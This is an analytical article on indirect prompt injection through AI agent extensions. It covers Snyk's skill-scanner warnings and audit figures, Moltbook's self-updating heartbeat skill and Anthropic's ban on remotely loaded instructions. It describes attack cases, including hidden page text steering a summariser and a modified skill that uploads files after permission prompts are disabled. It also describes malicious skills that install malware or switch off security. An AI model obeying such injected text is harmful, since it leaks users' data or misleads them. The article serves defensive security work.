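# Warning Users About AI Extensions That Load Downloaded Text into a Model's Context

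## How downloaded text can come to instruct a model

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model writes a request for an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. Users can install extensions that give the agent new instructions or tools. Many extensions download text while they run, such as web pages, documentation, bug reports and sometimes new instructions for the extension itself. The model reads this text alongside the user's request, so whoever wrote it has a chance to steer the agent. Scanners, extension directories and code editors have started to flag such extensions, forbid some of them, or ask the user before the model receives the text.

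Judging whether one of those flags is right requires knowing exactly what it claims and something about how the text reaches the model.

### Skills, MCP servers and plugins

A model's context is all the text it reads before it produces its next output. Extensions add to it in a few different ways.

A skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions called SKILL.md. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how the folder loads in stages. At startup, the name and short description of every installed skill go into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context. If the model judges a skill relevant to the user's request, it reads the whole of SKILL.md. That file can point to other files, which the model opens as needed, and to scripts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when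 the agent runs a script, only the output enters the context, not the source code. A script that downloads a page and prints it therefore adds the page to the context without the code that downloaded it.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared message format that Anthropic released in November 2024. According to the official documentation, a server can provide prompts (ready-made instructions), resources (data) and tools (functions the model can call). *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), by the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how a tool call works. The model formulates a request, a client library translates it into a protocol message, the server matches the message to a tool, and the tool's result returns by the same route. The message format is strict, but a result can contain any text, and the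 NSA warns that other agents may mistake such output for a prompt.

In its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, Anthropic defines a plugin as a directory of skills, MCP servers and other components that users install as one unit. The names and descriptions of the plugin's skills are in the model's context on every turn, even in sessions where nobody uses them. Anything the plugin runs has the user's own permissions.

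### One harmless request

Suppose a user has installed an entirely honest page-reading skill and asks for a summary of an article about bicycle gears.

1. The context holds the system prompt, including the skill's name and description, and the user's request.
2. The model matches the request to the description and reads SKILL.md, which directs it to download the page and reduce it to five points.
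3. The agent downloads the page. Its text enters the context with a label marking it as the output of a tool.
4. Somewhere in the page, perhaps in white type on a white background, stands a sentence addressed to AI systems: any assistant summarising this article should tell readers to buy their parts from a certain shop.
5. The model produces its next output from all of this together. It may ignore the sentence, it may mention that the page contains an odd instruction, or it may recommend the shop.

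If the model recommends the shop, it has been subjected to an indirect prompt injection, in which instructions in fetched text make a model do something its user did not ask for. Neither the user nor the skill's author did anything wrong. The damage here is one bad recommendation, but the page's author could do much more harm through an agent that can also read private files and send messages.

The phrase "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and researchers at first took it to mean users typing hostile prompts into a system themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the indirect version and showed it working on real products, including Bing Chat, whose sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read and summarise the page the user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model even when a human reader could not see them. Greshake and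 colleagues also pointed out that a short injection can direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, and they compared processing untrusted text to running arbitrary code.

How often step 5 goes wrong depends heavily on the wording of the hidden text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested almost exactly this scenario. An agent with access to a command line and a local file of secrets was asked to summarise a web page, and an attack succeeded if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. A plain fake user command planted in the page worked 0–2% of the time, except on one small model, where it worked 26% of the time. When the researchers made the planted text resemble a source the model treats as more authoritative, the rate rose to 56–70% across all the models. These were OpenAI models from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Still,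 the increase is a reason not to rely too heavily on a low success rate for the obvious form of an attack.

### Why the label on the text does not hold

The label that step 3 puts on the page does not guarantee that the model will treat the page as data. Older kinds of software can enforce that separation. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and the program can prevent this from working by sending the query and the user's values to the database separately, so that the database never treats a value as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that this fix can't be applied to language models, because commands and data arrive in a single stream and the model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can train a model to give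 the labelled instructions priority, or mark off the data more clearly, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish between instructions and data. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

Ye and his co-authors tested how models internally distinguish between sources of text. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of the labels a model uses (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, tool output) and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. In one model, text in the style of a user scored 99.7% as user text under the correct label, and still scored 87.6% after they relabelled it as tool output. So the model internally identified the source of text mostly by its style. Over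 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion between sources was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Labels are still useful because they lower the odds that a model will obey downloaded text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters, role labels and written warnings useful engineering practices that "do not create a hard security boundary". It lists research that might eventually produce one, such as separate policy software that decides which text may authorise an action. Until something like that works, an agent that reads text from strangers may obey it, and a flag on an extension can sensibly warn users of that risk.

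### Three situations that set off the same flag

A scanner that finds an extension downloading text has learned something real, but the finding fits at least three quite different situations.

**A malicious author** can put the attack in the extension itself. In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) edited a skill that Anthropic had published for working on PowerPoint files, adding a line that told the agent to run a backup script after each change. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server. When Claude Code asked permission to run Python commands, the researchers chose the option not to be asked again, and that approval allowed the upload to run. The agent then reported that it had made a backup. The injection was in the skill's own files, so the attack didn't need a poisoned web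 page.

**An honest extension can fetch text that others can write.** The bicycle summary is an example, as are most tools for search, documentation and reading email. The attacker is a third party who can edit the source of that text. Reading the extension's files more carefully will not help, because nothing in them is wrong.

An extension can fetch its own instructions by downloading text that the agent is meant to follow, which is called dynamic instruction loading. The author may have an ordinary reason, such as correcting a mistake without making every user reinstall. But a reviewer who approves the extension has approved a download command, and whoever controls the server can later change what it delivers. Li and colleagues note that a user's approval applies to the skill's identity, not to a particular version of its content. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner,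 Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) found that the skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, loads instructions this way. MCP servers can also change after approval, so a malicious author can combine both methods. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a server offered a benign instruction at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use.

The distinction matters for detection as well as for blame. A filter that looks for instructions inside data may work on an ordinary web page, since an article on bicycle gears shouldn't contain instructions for a model. The same filter doesn't work on a skill's own text, or on instructions the skill downloads on purpose, because both are supposed to instruct the model.

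Counts of risky extensions can also blur the distinction between these situations. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills, of which 17,822, about one in eight, referenced untrusted outside sources of instructions. They list the figure under honest skills that retrieve poisoned text, but the description fits dynamic instruction loading at least as well.

### Exposure warnings and malice verdicts

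An exposure warning means that an extension brings outside text into the context, regardless of anyone's motives. A malice verdict is a judgement that someone built the extension to harm its user. The same flag on an honest web-search skill would be correct as an exposure warning, because the skill's job is to read outside text, but false as a malice verdict.

It is also harder to judge whether an extension is malicious, because its files may not provide enough evidence. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 202 injection-task pairs, on which attacks against then-leading models succeeded up to 80% of the time. Many of the injected lines are harmful only in some settings. An instruction to copy each edited file to a certain server is correct behaviour if the company has approved that server for backups, but data theft if the company forbids transfers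 to unapproved destinations. A scanner that reads only the skill's text cannot distinguish these cases. It is much easier to determine whether an extension downloads text, although scripts can obscure that as well.

The table shows how the two readings differ, using an invented directory of 1,000 extensions in which a scanner flags 200 for downloading outside text. It counts the same 200 flags twice, once against each property.

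| Invented counts, 1,000 extensions | Property sought: reads outside text | Property sought: malicious |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged, has the property | 180 | 12 |
| Flagged, lacks it (false positive) | 20 | 188 |
| Not flagged, has it (missed) | 20 | 8 |
| Not flagged, lacks it | 780 | 792 |

The base rate is the share of all extensions that have a property, which is 20% for exposure (reading outside text) and 2% for malice. Precision is the share of flagged extensions that have the property. The flag's precision is 90% (180 of 200) as an exposure warning and 6% (12 of 200) as a malice verdict. Recall is the share of extensions with the property that the scanner flags, which is 90% for exposure and 60% (12 of 20) for malice. The false-positive rate is the share of extensions without the property that the scanner flags, which is 2.5% (20 of 800) for exposure and about 19% (188 of 980) for malice.

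People often mix up that last measure with the share of flags that are wrong. Under the malice reading the false-positive rate is 19%, yet 94% of the flags are wrong. The reason is the low base rate. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

A much better malice detector, with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, would still have a precision of only 27% at a base rate of 2%, compared with 82% at a base rate of 20%. The 2% base rate is probably more realistic for skills. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, or 1.9%, but they checked by hand only the skills their scanners had flagged, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

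Published precision figures also depend on which property and which flags they count. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) defines a skill as malicious if its behaviour would harm the installing user, the user's environment or the agent's intended operation, and treats offensive security tools separately. It reports a precision of 83%, but human reviewers confirmed only 131 of 359 flagged skills as malicious, or 36%. Adding the offensive tools brings the confirmed total to 211, or 59%. The 83% can be correct only for a different set of flags or a different definition of a hit, and a directory deciding whether to block skills based on such a detector would want to know which.

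## Snyk's two warnings and its audit of 3,984 skills

The security company Snyk makes a scanner called Agent Scan, which gives warning W011 to skills that read text written by strangers and W012 to skills that download their own instructions or code. In February 2026 Snyk ran the scanner over 3,984 skills and published how often each warning appeared in the whole collection and among the skills it had confirmed as malicious. Readers can use those figures to work out how much a warning should raise their suspicion of a skill's author.

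### How the scanner reaches a finding

Agent Scan, which Snyk called mcp-scan at the time of the audit, is a command-line tool. According to Snyk's documentation, it searches the user's machine for agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, lists their skills and MCP servers, and runs some checks locally and the rest on Snyk's own service. The text of the user's skills therefore leaves the machine. Scanning a local MCP server carries a further risk because the scanner has to start the server to get its tool descriptions, which means running whatever command the configuration file contains. By default, the scanner asks for permission each time.

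Snyk uses two kinds of checks. Deterministic rules always give the same answer for the same text. A rule might match a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. Snyk also uses language models that it has customised to judge whether a skill fits a category, such as "fetches untrusted content". These models can read the ordinary English that makes up much of a skill.

Each finding has a code, a score between 0 and 1, and a written reason. Snyk (2026) printed one of the scanner's reports in the blog post announcing the audit. It covered a skill that posed as a tool for managing skills from ClawHub, a skill marketplace. The skill's setup instructions contained an encoded command that would download a script from a bare internet address and run it. The scanner reported prompt injection, a suspicious download and malicious code, each with a score of 1.00. It also reported W011 with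 a score of 0.90, because the tool installs skills published by strangers, which the agent then reads.

The output describes that W011 finding as "high risk: 0.90", although W011 is a medium-level warning. The level is the same for every skill in the category, whereas the score seems to express how clearly this skill fits the category. So 0.90 shouldn't be taken as a 90% chance that the skill is malicious.

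### What W011 and W012 mean

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* is the scanner's list of codes (the scanner's output still carried Invariant's name in February). It separates "issues", which are threats the scanner has identified and the user should deal with quickly, from "warnings", which are potential threats to keep an eye on. Prompt injection, suspicious downloads and malicious code in a skill are issues, with the codes E004, E005 and E006, and they come close to being malice verdicts. W011 and W012 are exposure warnings:

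- **W011, exposure to untrusted third-party content.** The skill's purpose involves fetching or reading data from untrusted public sources, such as arbitrary websites or social media.
- **W012, unverifiable external dependency.** The skill fetches instructions or code from an external URL at run time, so whoever controls that URL can change the agent's behaviour without updating the skill.

Suppose a skill called trail-report tells the agent to read the latest posts on a hiking forum and summarise the condition of a path. It should get the W011 warning because anyone with a forum account can post text that the model may read, and none of that text is meant to instruct the model.

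Now suppose a skill called house-style edits press releases, and its SKILL.md tells the agent to download the current style guide from the author's server before each job and follow it. This skill should get W012. Far fewer people can write to that server, but the agent is supposed to obey what they write, so even a model that perfectly ignored instructions in data would follow a tampered style guide.

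A single skill can receive both warnings. Snyk's *ln-761-secret-scanner* (2026), a published audit, gives both to a skill that fetches its reference files from a public GitHub repository. W012 also covers downloaded code that may never enter the model's context, such as the standard build steps flagged in Snyk's *github-actions-workflows* (2026), so the number of W012 flags can't be used as a count of dynamic instruction loading.

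Both warnings rank as medium because they concern exposure. In Snyk's technical report on the audit, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reserve the critical level for behaviour that signals active compromise. Snyk likewise explains on *Skill Inspector*, a web page where anyone can submit a skill for scanning, that third-party content raises the risk of outside interference even when the skill is benign. The medium rating is reasonable for trail-report, whose sole purpose is to read a forum.

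The medium level is harder to defend for W012, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe fetching and executing outside content at run time as effectively a backdoor. But the ability to change a skill later is weak evidence that anyone plans to abuse it, and a critical rating would put house-style in the same class as malware.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise marketplaces to hold back skills with critical findings until someone has reviewed them, but they don't give this advice for medium findings. They also advise developers to make skills self-contained and leave updates to the marketplace. The developer of house-style could do that by putting the style guide in the skill's folder and publishing a new version whenever the guide changes. This wouldn't work for trail-report, because hikers need current forum posts.

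Snyk has since begun to retire the codes. On 8 October 2026, Snyk (2026) announced that the experimental agent-scan command in its general command-line tool now reports "risk indicators" instead. *Agent Supply Chain Security*, Snyk's documentation for a commercial product, still lists both categories under their descriptive names, each with a score from 0 to 1,000. By default, only a score of 600 or more raises an issue. Lower scores appear in the skill's risk profile, which a busy security team may never check, so it matters a lot whether an honest search skill reaches 600.

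Snyk has also changed the wording of the first category, from skills that "fetch or read" untrusted public content to skills with instructions to "fetch and act on" it. If Snyk applies the new wording literally, a skill that only summarises a forum might score lower than before. The old codes still appear, though. Snyk's *sparkscan-cordova* (2026), an audit dated 22 October, includes W012.

### Following a download through code

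A language-model judge and data-flow analysis can both detect exposure. Data-flow analysis produces evidence that a reviewer can check line by line.

Suppose trail-report includes a short script that downloads a forum page, strips out the formatting and prints the remaining text. When the agent runs the script, the printed text enters the model's context. A data-flow analyser treats the download as a source and marks its result as tainted. It follows the tainted text through each transformation and reports a finding if the text reaches a sink, in this case the print command. A simple search for download commands would also flag a script that fetches the page only to check that the site is up, but the data-flow analyser would not, because the page's text never reaches the output.

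*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a five-stage analyser for skills, one stage of which traces data in this way. That stage is designed to detect theft, so it traces data in the opposite direction. The source is a secret such as a password file, a typical transformation is encoding, and the sink is a request that sends the secret over the network. This stage carries more weight than any other because complete chains of that kind are rare in benign code. An honest search skill, however, does contain a complete chain from a web page to printed output. Finding one is therefore good evidence that a skill exposes the model to outside text, but very weak evidence about the author's motives.

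Data-flow analysis also needs code to analyse, and trail-report could work without the script. Its SKILL.md could include the instruction "check what hikers have posted about the path this week", and the agent would choose a browsing tool and fetch the pages itself. The forum text would still reach the context, but the skill would contain no URL, download command or variable to follow.

Chen and colleagues ran into a similar limit with malicious skills. They built 266, mostly by inserting attacks into real skills. With all five stages running, their analyser caught 26 of 28 attacks that sent data out. It caught only 5 of 12 prompt injections, and those 5 contained blocks of code that set off a keyword check. It had nothing to detect in injections written only in prose. It also caught only 8 of 29 attacks that fetch a remote script, the type most like W012, possibly because a one-line command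 to download and run a script reads no secret, so the chain has no first step. These groups are small and the researchers made the attacks themselves, so the rates are rough.

A language-model judge can follow the same path in prose. Snyk's *github* (2026) explains W011 by tracing outsiders' comments from GitHub, through the response to a command, into the model's context. But a judge can also get the path wrong. Snyk's *codearts-issue* (2026) gives W012 a score of 0.90 because the skill reads a file in a neighbouring folder. This is a false positive by W012's own definition, since no external URL is involved. An injection in the skill could also, in principle, manipulate the judge, because the judge is a language model reading text that an attacker may have written.

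Combining the two methods can save money. Chen and colleagues report that their static analysis processes more than 100 skills per second, while a language model reviews about one. They propose running static analysis on every skill and sending the language model only the roughly 2% that static analysis can't classify with confidence. This may work well for malicious code, but for exposure warnings it would miss the prose version of trail-report. Static analysis would classify that version as harmless, so it would never reach the language model, which could detect the exposure.

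### The February 2026 audit

Snyk scanned ClawHub while daily submissions were rising from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 by early February. Publishing a skill there required a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account, with no security review. For comparison, Snyk also scanned the 100 most-used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. Its two write-ups are inconsistent about whether the total of 3,984 includes those 100, but the difference is too small to affect what follows.

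The scanner found at least one problem in 1,467 skills (36.8%) and at least one critical problem in 534 (13.4%). Some of the 76 skills that the researchers confirmed as malicious contained instructions for the agent to install malware from an outside site, often in a password-protected archive that antivirus software can't open. Others contained disguised commands to upload the user's data, or instructions to switch off security measures. Eight of the 76 were still available on ClawHub when Snyk published.

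In the headline of its blog post, Snyk reported these results as prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads. But the post's own table shows that the prompt-injection detector flagged 2.6% of ClawHub skills. The 1,467 figure is the number of skills with any finding, including those flagged only for an exposure warning such as W011 or for careless handling of passwords. It is about 19 times the number of confirmed malicious skills.

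The post also says that anyone who installed a skill in the past month has a 13% chance of having one with a critical flaw. That would follow only if people picked skills at random. The critical detectors found nothing in the skills.sh top 100, which presumably account for a large share of real installations.

W011 fired on 17.7% of ClawHub skills, 9% of the skills.sh top 100 and 54% of the confirmed malicious skills. W012 fired on 2.9%, 2% and 21% of the same three groups. Both warnings were more common among the malicious skills. The 54% is W011's recall, the share of malicious skills it flags. A user who sees the warning needs its precision, the chance that a flagged skill is malicious.

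### What a flag implies

If the 76 confirmed malicious skills are among the 3,984 audited, they make up 1.9% of the total. W011 flagged 17.7% of all the skills, or about 705, and 54% of the malicious ones, or about 41. So about 6% of W011 flags were on confirmed malicious skills. For W012, the share was about 14%, or about 16 of 116 flags.

The table repeats the calculation for some of the scanner's other findings. All counts except 534 and 76 are reconstructed from rounded percentages, so they could be off by a few.

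| Finding | Skills flagged | Confirmed malicious among them | Share of flags on malicious skills | Share of the 76 flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt injection (E004) | 104 | 69 | 66% | 91% |
| Malicious code (E006) | 211 | 76 | 36% | 100% |
| Suspicious download (E005) | 434 | 76 | 18% | 100% |
| Any critical finding | 534 | 76 | 14% | 100% |
| Third-party content (W011) | 705 | 41 | 6% | 54% |
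| Unverifiable dependency (W012) | 116 | 16 | 14% | 21% |
| Direct access to money (W009) | 347 | 8 | 2% | 10% |

A W011 flag roughly triples the chance that a skill is malicious, and a W012 flag multiplies it by about seven. But W012 misses 60 of the 76 malicious skills, while W011 misses 35. A warning that a skill can move money barely changes the chance that it is malicious.

If ClawHub had blocked every skill with a W011 flag, it would have removed 664 other skills to stop 41 malicious ones, or about 16 for each. Blocking on W012 would have removed 100 others to stop 16, or about 6 for each. Neither policy would have stopped any confirmed malicious skill that the critical findings had missed, since all 76 already had flags for both malicious code and suspicious downloads. This evidence gives no reason to use W011 or W012 to look for malicious authors. If the warnings are worth having,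 it's because they alert users to harm that somebody else could do through an honest skill, or that an author could do later.

The level of a warning is evidently a poor guide to how often the flagged skill is malicious. Skills flagged with W012, a medium warning, are malicious as often as skills with critical findings, when all kinds of critical finding are counted together. Most critical findings come from the suspicious-download detector, which also flags hundreds of skills that nobody has confirmed as malicious.

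The fake ClawHub tool suggests why W011 flags so many malicious skills. The scanner flagged the tool for installing skills from a public registry, which was part of the cover story, while the actual attack was the encoded command. Attackers imitate useful tools, and useful tools tend to read outside text, so the 54% may partly reflect which tools attackers like to imitate.

The same report helps explain why W012 misses so much. The skill contained an instruction to download and run a remote script, which seems to fit the definition of W012, but the scanner put the command under the three critical codes instead, and W012 doesn't appear in the report. The low figure of 21% therefore probably depends partly on how Snyk divides its categories, as well as on how attackers behave.

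The 6% and 14% also apply only to a collection like ClawHub in early 2026. Among the top 100 skills on skills.sh, W011 fired on nine and W012 on two, with no critical findings. A user who sees W011 on a well-known skill should therefore assume that the chance it is malicious is well below 6%. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that download counts can be inflated, and they saw malicious skills with significant counts before the marketplace removed them.

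### Doubts about the figures

Snyk claims in its blog post that the critical detectors have a recall of 90–100%, but it measured recall on 76 malicious skills that its own scanner had flagged. If ClawHub had held another 24 malicious skills that the scanner missed, the malicious-code detector's recall would have been 76% rather than 100%. Two detectors fired on all 76 skills, as one would expect if reviewers had used those two flags to decide where to look.

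This problem is worst for W012. If the owner of house-style planned to attack but was still serving an ordinary style guide in February, a reviewer who opened the skill then would have found a download command and a harmless document, and could not have confirmed that the skill was malicious. The 14% figure leaves out every such skill, so it may be too low by an unknown amount.

Snyk's claim of a 0% false-positive rate for its critical detectors needs similar care. The figure comes from the skills.sh top 100, and Snyk says in the same post that it tuned its detectors to avoid false positives on widely adopted skills. Even without tuning, finding none in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. On ClawHub, 458 skills had a critical finding that nobody confirmed as malicious, which is 12% of all the skills outside the malicious set. Some may be malicious, and others may be dangerously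 careless. If "critical" is read as "malicious", the false-positive rate could be anywhere up to 12%.

The 76 malicious skills are also not independent of one another. Snyk counted a skill again whenever someone republished it under a new name or account, and it traced more than 40 skills with the same pattern to one account. If most of those are in the malicious set, one author's template largely determines the 54% and the 21%. Including skills built from a different template could change either figure substantially, especially the one for W012, which is based on about 16 skills.

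The two write-ups also disagree about how many ClawHub skills contain hardcoded secrets, meaning passwords and access keys left in a skill's text. The rate is 10.9% in Snyk's blog post and 0.7% in the report by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, which elsewhere gives a count of 34 skills, or about 0.9% of 3,984. The 10.9% may well be a copying error, because it is identical to the rate for suspicious downloads. The discrepancy affects how useful the detector looks, since about 24 of the 76 malicious skills contained secrets. If it flagged 434 skills, 6% of those were malicious, and it was one of the weakest signs of malice in the audit; if it flagged 34, 71% were malicious, and it was the strongest. The figures for W011 and W012 are the same in both write-ups, but this is only weak evidence that they are correct, because both write-ups come from one company's analysis of one dataset.

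Snyk sells protection against the risks it was counting, and its post ends by offering to help readers choose skills. This commercial interest probably influenced the headline more than the count of 76. Snyk named the eight skills that were still available and their authors, and it says the complete dataset is on GitHub, so outsiders can check the work.

Neither write-up reports W011's precision as an exposure warning, that is, how many of the roughly 705 flagged skills actually bring outside text into the model's context. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say only that, on manual review, the rates for the medium and high categories reflected genuine concerns and bad practices. For a directory deciding whether to show W011 to its users, the warning's precision matters more than the 6%.

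### Why another company counted 52%

PromptArmor, which also sells security monitoring for AI tools, reports in *50% of AI Skills Include External Packages or URLs* that 545,555 of 1,046,413 unique skills, or 52.1%, reach an external package or URL. W011 and W012 together can have covered a far smaller share of skills on ClawHub, at most about 21% even if no skill had both.

Most of the gap comes from what PromptArmor counted, which is broader than the word "reach" suggests. A skill qualifies if it refers to an external URL (522,456 skills) or imports an external software package (133,074), and about 110,000 do both. The largest group of URLs is links to code-hosting sites such as GitHub, found in 305,044 skills. Some of those skills will fetch instructions from these sites, but a link to the author's GitHub home page seems to count too. The URLs also include links to documentation in 82,084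 skills and placeholder or example addresses in 65,269. Many of the other skills send data out or install software, which doesn't necessarily put a stranger's text in the model's context.

The collections also differ. PromptArmor gathered about 1.95 million listings from six marketplaces and removed skills with duplicate content. Only 8,078 of those listings came from ClawHub, the source of nearly all of Snyk's sample. Skills elsewhere may use outside sources more often, but comparing the two counts can't establish this because they measure different properties.

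PromptArmor's broad definition better suits its customers, who want to know which skills a company should review before allowing them. A skill that sends documents to another AI provider may break the company's rules on data even if nothing it downloads could mislead the model. The definition would work poorly for an exposure warning because it would flag half of all skills, many of them for a link in a footnote. It would also miss some exposed skills. The prose version of trail-report contains no package or URL, so it would fall in the other 47.9%.

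## Moltbook's self-updating skill and Anthropic's ban on instructions loaded from outside

Snyk gives W012 to skills whose behaviour can change after the user has installed them. The best-known example is the skill for Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans can officially only browse. According to The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr launched the network in January 2026, and most of its agents run on OpenClaw, an assistant that works on the user's own computer. The skill makes each agent fetch instructions from Moltbook's server every few hours. Anthropic bans this design from its extension directories. A less drastic policy would allow it but require the user's consent to each new version of the instructions.

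### How the heartbeat works

The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the skill's installation commands in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026). Those commands and the part of the heartbeat file that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues printed give the following sequence.

1. The user sends the agent a message telling it to read a file on Moltbook's site and follow the instructions there.
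2. The agent downloads the file and saves it as SKILL.md. It also saves a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a file about messaging and a small file with the version number.
3. SKILL.md directs the agent to add an entry to its own list of periodic tasks, which OpenClaw works through at regular intervals. Under this entry, if at least four hours have passed since the last Moltbook check, the agent downloads the heartbeat file from Moltbook and follows it.
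4. The heartbeat file begins with a version check. The agent downloads the current version number and compares it with the saved one.
5. If the number is new, the agent downloads SKILL.md and HEARTBEAT.md again and writes them over the old copies.
6. The agent continues with the other tasks in the heartbeat file, such as checking the status of its account.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that the skill downloads its own instructions again on every run, although in their listing the files change only when the version number does. The entry in step 3 explains the difference, because it makes the agent fetch the heartbeat file and follow it on every run, whatever the version number. Moltbook's operator can therefore give the agents new instructions without announcing a new version. The version check wouldn't offer much protection even if it covered this file, because the number comes from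 the same server as the text.

### What an approval at installation covers

Even if a user carefully reads all four files before installing the skill and finds nothing wrong, the agent may be following a different heartbeat file four hours later. A better scanner wouldn't solve this, because the harmful text may not exist yet when the scan runs.

By editing only the heartbeat file, the operator could tell every agent to post an advertisement or hand over its owner's private files. Some agents might refuse, and the others could do only what their permissions allow. An intruder on the server could do the same. Because active agents check in every few hours, a malicious file left up for an afternoon would probably reach most of them. The damage could also outlast the break-in, because an overwritten SKILL.md stays on the user's disk after the operator cleans the server. If the intruder's text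 also told agents to point their periodic task at another server, they would never receive the operator's correction.

Moltbook had a serious security failure in its first week. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a key in the site's public code that let anyone read and change the whole database, which held 1.5 million registered agents belonging to about 17,000 people. Wiz's researchers edited a live post to confirm this, and Moltbook fixed the last flaw about three hours after their first message. They showed they could change posts, which agents read as other people's content, but did not show they could change the skill files. The incident therefore illustrates the risk behind W011 rather than W012, though it gives some reason to doubt how well Moltbook guarded the rest of its site.

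Control of a server can also change hands legally. In March 2026, Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its founders, according to the Associated Press' *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026). A Meta executive said existing users could continue for now, according to The Hans India. A user who had decided to trust the two founders would then have an agent following instructions from a much larger company, although nothing on the user's machine had changed.

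Copies of the skill can add yet another party who supplies instructions. Open Skill Index's *Awesome-omni-skill moltbook* shows a version whose periodic task fetches its heartbeat file from another organisation's GitHub repository. Nothing suggests that this organisation means harm, but a user who installs a skill called "moltbook" would hardly expect instructions to come from that organisation.

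Automated audits detect the mechanism but report it differently. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *moltbook* (2026), a security audit displayed at skills.sh, gives one version of the skill a medium rating. That version's developer had written a filter that checks Moltbook posts for more than 20 injection patterns, but Moltbook could still replace the skill's core instructions "without user oversight of the new content". VirusTotal's *Moltbook* (2026), an audit of another copy, describes the same mechanism as suspicious and high-risk, with no clear evidence of harmful intent. Yet the page is labeled "Pass" at the top and lists zero findings. That label is defensible as a verdict on malice but wrong as a warning about exposure, and a user who reads only the label won't learn that the skill can change.

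### Anthropic's clause F

Anthropic reviews the MCP servers, skills and plugins listed in its directories. Section 2 of its Software Directory Policy, dated 15 April 2026, sets rules for software that gives its model, Claude, tools or capabilities through written descriptions (Anthropic, 2026). Clause F forbids such software from telling Claude to "dynamically pull behavioral instructions from external sources" and carry them out. The Moltbook heartbeat does almost exactly this. The clause also rules out the house-style skill from Snyk's warnings, which downloads its author's current style guide before each job and follows it.

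Clause D bans software from intentionally making Claude call other outside tools, and clause E bans it from interfering with Claude's use of other tools. Both make an exception for what a user has "requested and intended". Clause F has no such exception, and neither does clause G, which bans hidden or encoded instructions.

Anthropic's policy gives no reason for the difference, but a plausible one is that users cannot intend the contents of instructions nobody has written yet. Someone who asks for a particular tool knows roughly what they are asking for, but someone who agrees to let an extension load instructions next month does not. If so, an exception for informed users would cover very few real cases. One might be a company whose employees want an editing skill to follow whatever their press office publishes that morning, which clause F also rules out.

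The clause restricts the software, and users can still give such an order directly. Someone who tells Claude to read a style guide on the web and follow it isn't breaking a directory rule. Moltbook's installation works the same way, since the user sends the first message. The problem under clause F starts with the periodic task, because the skill then sends the agent back without the user asking.

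Under its review criteria, Anthropic also rejects connectors (its name for MCP servers in its directory) whose tool descriptions direct Claude to pull behavioural instructions from external sources. This wording covers a tool's description but not its results. Suppose the author of house-style turned the skill into a connector with a tool described as "returns the current style guide". The description would probably pass because it is accurate and gives Claude no orders, even though the tool would return a page of orders. Clause F is broad enough to cover this connector, but a reviewer would have to check what the tool returns, and the author can change that after the review.

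Claude's permission settings wouldn't catch it either. Developers must label each tool as read-only or destructive, and Claude can run read-only tools without asking the user each time. The protocol's own blog suggests using the labels this way when the server is trusted (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool that fetches a style guide is correctly labeled read-only because it changes nothing on any server. But the risk here is how the fetched text affects the model, and the label describes only what the tool does to files and accounts.

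How well the ban works also depends on how Anthropic checks connectors. Anthropic scans each submitted connector automatically and lists it as "Community" by default. Reviewers test tools by hand only for connectors that Anthropic selects for its "Verified" label. An automatic scan should catch an explicit instruction to fetch a file and follow it, but it may well miss "consult the latest guidance on our site before answering", since that guidance could be either documentation or commands to the model. If so, the ban most affects developers who state plainly what their extension does.

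Anthropic also requires developers to verify that they own or control any external resources their software retrieves, a rule that could affect a much larger number of honest tools. Taken literally, it would exclude the trail-report skill, because its author doesn't own the hiking forum it summarises. The connector criteria also allow services that the developer legitimately passes requests on to, so Anthropic presumably applies the rule less literally. Clause F is better targeted because it lets trail-report read the forum as long as the skill doesn't tell Claude to obey what it finds there.

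### Asking the user instead

If a directory allowed remote instructions with the user's consent, the user would need to see the exact address the text comes from, the full text, and, after the first approval, what has changed since. The address matters because of cases like the copied Moltbook skill. The request for consent also has to come before the model reads the text, because a model that has read a malicious instruction may act on it or describe it misleadingly. For the same reason, ordinary software should display the request instead of relying on the model to summarise it.

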